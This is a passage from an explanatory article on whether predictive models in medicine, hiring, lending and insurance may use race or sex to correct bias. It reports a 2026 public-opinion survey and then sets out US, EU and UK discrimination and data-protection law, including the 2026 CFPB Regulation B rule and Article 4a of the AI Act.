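The kidney equation illustrates the first problem. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from before 2021, which contain estimated GFR but not creatinine. Two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine, but the records give the non-Black patient a GFR of 18 and the Black patient 20.9. Deleting race from the dataset leaves this difference in place and removes the information the model would need to undo the multiplier. The hospital could fix this by recovering the original creatinine results and recalculating every estimate. That won't be enough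 if the label is a past referral to a specialist, because doctors made those referrals using the old numbers.

### What the public prefers

Patients may object to race in medical equations even when it improves predictions, or accept it where experts have removed it. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* surveyed 994 people in 43 countries in January 2026, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic categories. More respondents were comfortable than uncomfortable with the use of race or ethnicity in a hypothetical cancer calculator, by a margin of 62.4 percentage points. The margin was only 14.5 points for postcode, which developers might use as a social measure in place of race.

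Respondents also preferred race-specific versions of the lung, kidney and heart calculators more often than race-free ones (40.0% to 47.6%, depending on the calculator, compared with 16.7% to 28.2%). While 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity, 87.9% were comfortable with their use if a clinician explained why. The results were similar among people who had experienced racism in healthcare.

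Many respondents still disliked the categories. For the heart equations, which have formulas only for Black and white patients, 42.9% disagreed that the categories represented them well. The respondents were online-panel volunteers with a median age of 32, so most were younger than the patients who usually need these calculators.

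## What the law allows in the United States and Europe

Using race in a medical calculator has public support, but in hiring and lending, US law mostly forbids giving a model the sensitive attribute, even to remove an introduced disparity. European law is often as strict about individual decisions, but it explicitly lets developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

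US discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. Using a model that takes the trait as an input can lead to a disparate treatment claim, because two applicants who differ only in the trait can get different scores. Removing the trait from the inputs still leaves room for a disparate impact claim if the model's results differ between groups.

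Introduced disparity is not the legal test for either claim. In a disparate-impact case about hiring, courts usually start from the groups' selection rates, regardless of the gap in the labels. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the hiring test, an employer with a cut-off of 0.5 invites 20% of the women and 80% of the men, so the women's rate is a quarter of the men's. In the music test, the rates are 47.5% and 52.5%, a ratio of 0.90. That model would pass the four-fifths rule, although it creates a gap where the labels have none.

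An employer can defend a practice that has an unequal effect by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with a less unequal effect. A model that takes sex as an input would probably not count as such an alternative, even if it were fairer and more accurate, because using it could itself be disparate treatment.

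### Employment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating against an individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court applied it to an accurate prediction about a group in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for a woman. The department therefore made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men. The Court accepted the statistics but held the practice unlawful, because the statute protects individuals and many women would not live as long as the average man.

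Like an optimal aware model, the pension plan matched each group's average contribution to that group's average cost and introduced no disparity. After *Manhart*, an employer cannot defend a sex-based prediction merely by showing that it is right on average. Title VII allows an employer to require a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job truly depends on it, but this exception is narrow and does not cover race.

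Congress added a more specific ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of a protected trait. During the 1980s, the US Employment Service had ranked job seekers' aptitude test scores within their own racial group, so a Black and a white applicant with the same raw score could receive different percentiles. The Act also rules out the separate cut-offs that Zeng and colleagues derived.

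The 1991 ban may also cover an aware model, but this is less certain. A developer could argue that the model calculates a new score without changing the test result. But if an employer used the music school's aware model, a failed test would lead to a score of 0.136 for a woman and 0.050 for a man. A court could easily describe that as adjusting a test result by sex.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing unequal results. The city of New Haven gave firefighters promotion exams, found that no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion, and discarded the results. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that, while designing a test, an employer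 may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity.

After *Ricci*, it is riskier for a developer to change the scores of people who have already applied than to correct a model for future applicants. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argued that the decision does not stop an employer from checking a model for bias and improving it for future applicants. Unlike the New Haven firefighters, those applicants have not prepared for a particular test or earned a place under it.

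Men and white applicants can sue for discrimination on the same terms as anyone else. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that made members of majority groups produce extra evidence. An employer that adopted an aware model to help women could therefore face claims from men whose scores fell.

Disparate-impact claims remain part of Title VII because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. But President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits.

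### Courts, universities and other public bodies

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution governs public bodies. A government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few policies pass this test. Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test, but the government still needs a very persuasive justification. A neutral policy with an unequal effect usually raises no constitutional problem, because challengers have had to prove a discriminatory purpose since *Washington v. Davis* (1976). A public agency's blind model can therefore introduce a large racial disparity without violating the clause, as long as nobody intended it.

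*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but because it accepts federal money, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act holds it to the same standard as a public university. The Court objected that the universities' racial categories were imprecise, that their goals were too vague to measure and that their programmes relied on stereotypes. It still allowed colleges to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. Although the decision concerned diversity rather than predictive accuracy, it leaves little room for the race-aware admissions model that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed.

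The Supreme Court has also condemned the use of race to predict crime. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the defendant's own lawyer had called a psychologist who told a Texas jury that being Black made a defendant statistically more likely to be violent. The Court held that the lawyer's performance was constitutionally inadequate, and that even brief testimony of this kind could have affected the death sentence.

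The law is less clear about sex. *Craig v. Boren* (1976) concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. By the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Although the men's rate was eleven times as high, the Supreme Court struck down the law because the figures were a poor reason to restrict the other 98% of men.

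In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in a risk score. Eric Loomis had challenged his six-year prison sentence partly because the judge had seen a COMPAS score that took account of his sex. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The court held that using sex to make the score more accurate served both defendants and the justice system, and did not have a discriminatory purpose. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex. It required future scores to come with warnings about the tool's limits.

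*Loomis* gives only limited support to aware models. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, so the court did not decide an equal-protection claim, and only Wisconsin's courts have to follow the decision. Sonja Starr had already argued in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014) that sentencing by sex is unconstitutional. Her reason was that the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected generalisations about women and men that were true on average. *Craig* supports her argument. But evidence from Broward County shows that a sex-neutral score overstates women's risk. Including sex can correct this, whereas Oklahoma's beer law had no comparable benefit for the people it restricted.

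### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to nearly all lending. It forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

Age is the only protected trait that a credit-scoring model may use, provided that the model is statistically sound and doesn't penalize older applicants for their age. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rules out the others: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied could not lawfully have switched to their aware model.

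From 1977, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could meet that need as well. The CFPB's new rule, published on 22 April 2026, removed this test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

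| Lender's practice | Before 21 July 2026 | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex as an input to a credit score | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Neutral feature chosen as a proxy in order to disadvantage a group | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Blind model with an unintended and unjustified unequal effect | Could be unlawful | Lawful under this Act |
| For-profit lender's special programme open only to one race or sex | Lawful under certain conditions | Unlawful |

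The CFPB reasons that a statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of an action. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, which the CFPB reads as a reference to the lender's reasons.

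Critics have a strong reply in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), where the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, even though that part contains no such wording about effects. The CFPB answers that an exemption for property appraisers in the same part made sense only if Congress expected disparate-impact claims, and that the credit statute has no equivalent exemption. Critics can also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use employment cases as a guide. The CFPB considers this insufficient without support in the statute's text.

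The Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does, and two have held that it does, without analysing the wording. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two non-profit fair-lending organisations and two consultancies filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute and beyond the CFPB's powers, and that the acting director's appointment makes it invalid in any case, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on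 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The rule was in effect in late 2026, but Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a continuing legal battle over it.

If the challengers win, lenders may still avoid liability for what they did before the ruling, because the statute protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates the rule.

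### What the credit rule means for introduced disparity

Suppose a lender's blind model introduces a disparity between two groups that repay equally often, because one feature is biased like the initial music test. Regulation B forbids the lender from adding the protected trait to remove the disparity. The CFPB reads the credit statute as imposing no liability for leaving the disparity in place, provided that the lender didn't intend it.

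Before July 2026, the threat of a disparate-impact claim gave lenders a reason to look for another remedy, such as replacing the biased feature or choosing an equally accurate blind model with a smaller gap. The CFPB argues that lenders who fear liability will examine the racial effects of their policies and start balancing outcomes by race, which would itself be discrimination. It also worries that they will avoid new methods that might expand credit. The first concern applies to a lender that manipulates approval rates, but it applies less well to a lender that replaces a feature because it mispredicts repayment for one group, since a better feature makes the model more accurate.

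The new wording may discourage some corrections too. It still bans neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone "designed or applied" them with "the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. The word "advantaging" could cover a model that gives people higher scores for a feature because women tend to have it, such as long hair in Lipton and colleagues' simulation. A lender that searched for a less unequal model would need to show that it was improving its predictions rather than favouring a group.

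Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race from names and addresses to test their models. The CFPB declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The new rule does not ban testing, and Regulation B separately protects certain voluntary self-tests, but lenders must judge for themselves what testing is allowed.

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws allow them for other loans. The change therefore matters most for personal loans, car loans and credit cards in states without such laws. Federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

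### Patient care

US health law is more open to aware models. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a Section 1557 rule on "patient care decision support tools", which range from complex AI systems to paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

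The rule does not ban such inputs outright. A hospital could keep a cancer model that used race if it had good evidence that the model predicted better and helped patients. It would have more trouble defending the old kidney equation. Hospitals have to look for problems only in tools that use protected traits as inputs. The cost-prediction model that gave Black patients lower priority for extra care did not use race, so a hospital could miss it, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

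In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated the parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The ruling left the duties concerning race, age and the other traits in force, and they remained so at the end of 2025. The executive order against disparate-impact liability also applies to the health department, so the federal government may take little action against hospital tools that omit race but have unequal effects.

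### Does using the trait for accuracy count as discrimination?

Legal scholars disagree about whether every use of a protected trait is disparate treatment. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that the law does not forbid every such use. On her view, an algorithm might be allowed to use race to decide how much weight to give another feature. Zink and colleagues' cancer model is an example, since it uses race partly to give less weight to family history for Black patients, for whom it is less informative.

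Her argument is stronger where the trait only corrects a faulty measurement, as in the linear version of the music course. The ordinary version of the course is harder to defend, because the aware model gives every woman who failed the initial test a higher score than any man who failed it, whatever her real ability, and *Manhart* counts against doing that. A worker or borrower could also point out that Title VII and Regulation B contain no general exception for accuracy.

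Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that many technical methods for making models fair could conflict with the Supreme Court's decisions on affirmative action. They looked for a firmer legal basis in cases about government contracts, which let a public body use race to remedy discrimination it was responsible for, if it documents the harm and limits the remedy to match. In its 2023 admissions ruling, the Court still recognised remedying such discrimination as a reason to use race. That justification would help a city that could show how its own past practices had distorted a feature, but not a company that only wanted better predictions.

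In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim reaches a more permissive conclusion by separating the stages of building a model. She argues that many steps to remove bias are not disparate treatment, so they don't need to meet the strict conditions for affirmative action. For example, a developer might use race to discover that the training data omit part of the population, or that a label is less accurate for one group. In her view, nobody has a right to benefit from the flawed model the developer would otherwise have used.

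Using the trait only in training is therefore safer than using it to score individuals. *Ricci* allows efforts to design a fair test, which supports Yang and Dobbie's view that their pretrial methods are constitutional.

Recent school cases also offer some support. Officials who wanted a more diverse intake at a selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a race-neutral process that reserved places for top students from each middle school. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024. Two justices objected, so a future challenge could succeed. A model whose developers used race in every training calculation is also more vulnerable to a legal challenge than an admissions process that never used students' race.

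Using the sensitive attribute only in training may satisfy a court but leave the problem unsolved, as averaging out does on the music course. Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that credit law focuses too much on which inputs a lender uses, and she recommends testing the model's outputs instead. By contrast, the CFPB's 2026 rule keeps the ban on sensitive inputs and drops liability for unintended results.

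### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law draws a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Separate directives cover race, sex, and traits such as religion, disability and age. EU law forbids racial discrimination in both work and services, but its rules on religion, disability and age mainly concern work.

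An organisation can justify indirect discrimination, but it can defend direct discrimination only under specific exceptions, and there is no general exception for better predictions. A lender in the EU would therefore struggle to defend a model that gave a man a worse score than an otherwise identical woman. Unlike a US lender under the CFPB's reading, it could also be liable for a blind model that unintentionally disadvantaged people of one race or sex without justification.

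The best-known ruling on accurate predictions concerns insurance. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge women and men the same, but it let member states permit differences based on relevant and accurate statistics. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exception because it had no time limit and could have postponed equal treatment indefinitely. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to ignore sex when setting individual premiums and benefits in new contracts.

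Under European Commission guidelines, insurers may still collect data on customers' sex and use it to estimate total costs and check that overall premiums cover claims, as long as it doesn't change what an individual pays. They may also use real risk factors that are related to sex. The Commission's example is engine size, which can affect the price of car insurance even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. But if an unreliable feature causes a blind pricing model to overcharge women, the insurer must improve the feature, since it can't add a correction for sex.

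Using a proxy can be direct discrimination if someone chooses it because of the protected trait. In *CHEZ* (2015), a company had placed electricity meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, instead of at the usual 1.7 metres. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done so for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to bring the complaint, because she had suffered the same treatment.

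### Sensitive data and the AI Act

A European developer also needs permission to hold the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may process them only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer can test for a gap between women and men under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Guessing ethnic origin from a name may not avoid the restriction, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can also count as special category data.

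The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a limited permission for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it with a wider one. Under Article 4a, introduced by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies that develop or use any AI system may now exceptionally process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. They must meet all of these conditions:

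- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and nobody passes the data to outsiders.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
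- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For systems that are not high-risk, and for organisations that merely use a high-risk one, Article 4a applies only if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not oblige these organisations to look for bias. The recital explaining the change gives the example of public authorities that score permit and licence applications, where a biased score could shut some groups out of public services.

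According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in their joint opinion on the draft that such processing remain subject to a strict-necessity test, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps that test for every organisation but allows many more of them to do the processing.

### Testing a model or scoring a person

Article 4a does not state whether an organisation may give a model a person's ethnic origin to score them. A developer could argue that the article allows this, because the correction on the music course works only if the model receives every new student's sex.

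However, the more natural reading of Article 4a is that it covers testing and retraining but not routine use of sensitive data in individual predictions. Its conditions treat the processing as exceptional and require the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. This fits a temporary project better than a model that needs everyone's ethnic origin for as long as it runs. The explanatory recital ties the permission to the GDPR's rules on special categories of data but does not mention Article 22 of the GDPR, which separately restricts fully automated decisions based on such data.

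Even a broader reading of Article 4a would not make an aware model lawful. The article permits data processing but creates no exception to the ban on direct discrimination, so an employer allowed to hold data on applicants' ethnic origin could still break the law by scoring them differently because of it.

A European developer could collect ethnic origin from a sample of volunteers, measure the introduced disparity, find the feature responsible and replace it. The developer could also use the sample to train a model with averaging out, then delete the data. If no better feature exists, the developer may be able to measure a disparity like the one on the music course but have no lawful way to apply the correction that would remove it.

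### The United Kingdom

British law still closely resembles EU law on these points. The Equality Act 2010 forbids direct discrimination, which an organisation can generally justify only when the trait is age. It also forbids indirect discrimination unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The ban on sex-based insurance premiums still applies after Brexit, but insurers may use age if they rely on reasonable evidence about risk.

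Good intentions are no defence to direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council wanted to help people on low incomes. A developer who added sex to a model to make it fairer would face the same difficulty in relying on a good motive.

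Public bodies must also consider how their systems affect different groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had broken this duty when they tried out facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

British data protection law settles the question that Article 4a leaves open. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, but not to take measures or make decisions about a particular person. Anyone can ask an organisation in writing to stop using their data this way. A British lender can therefore rely on this provision to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, but not to use an applicant's ethnic origin to calculate their score.
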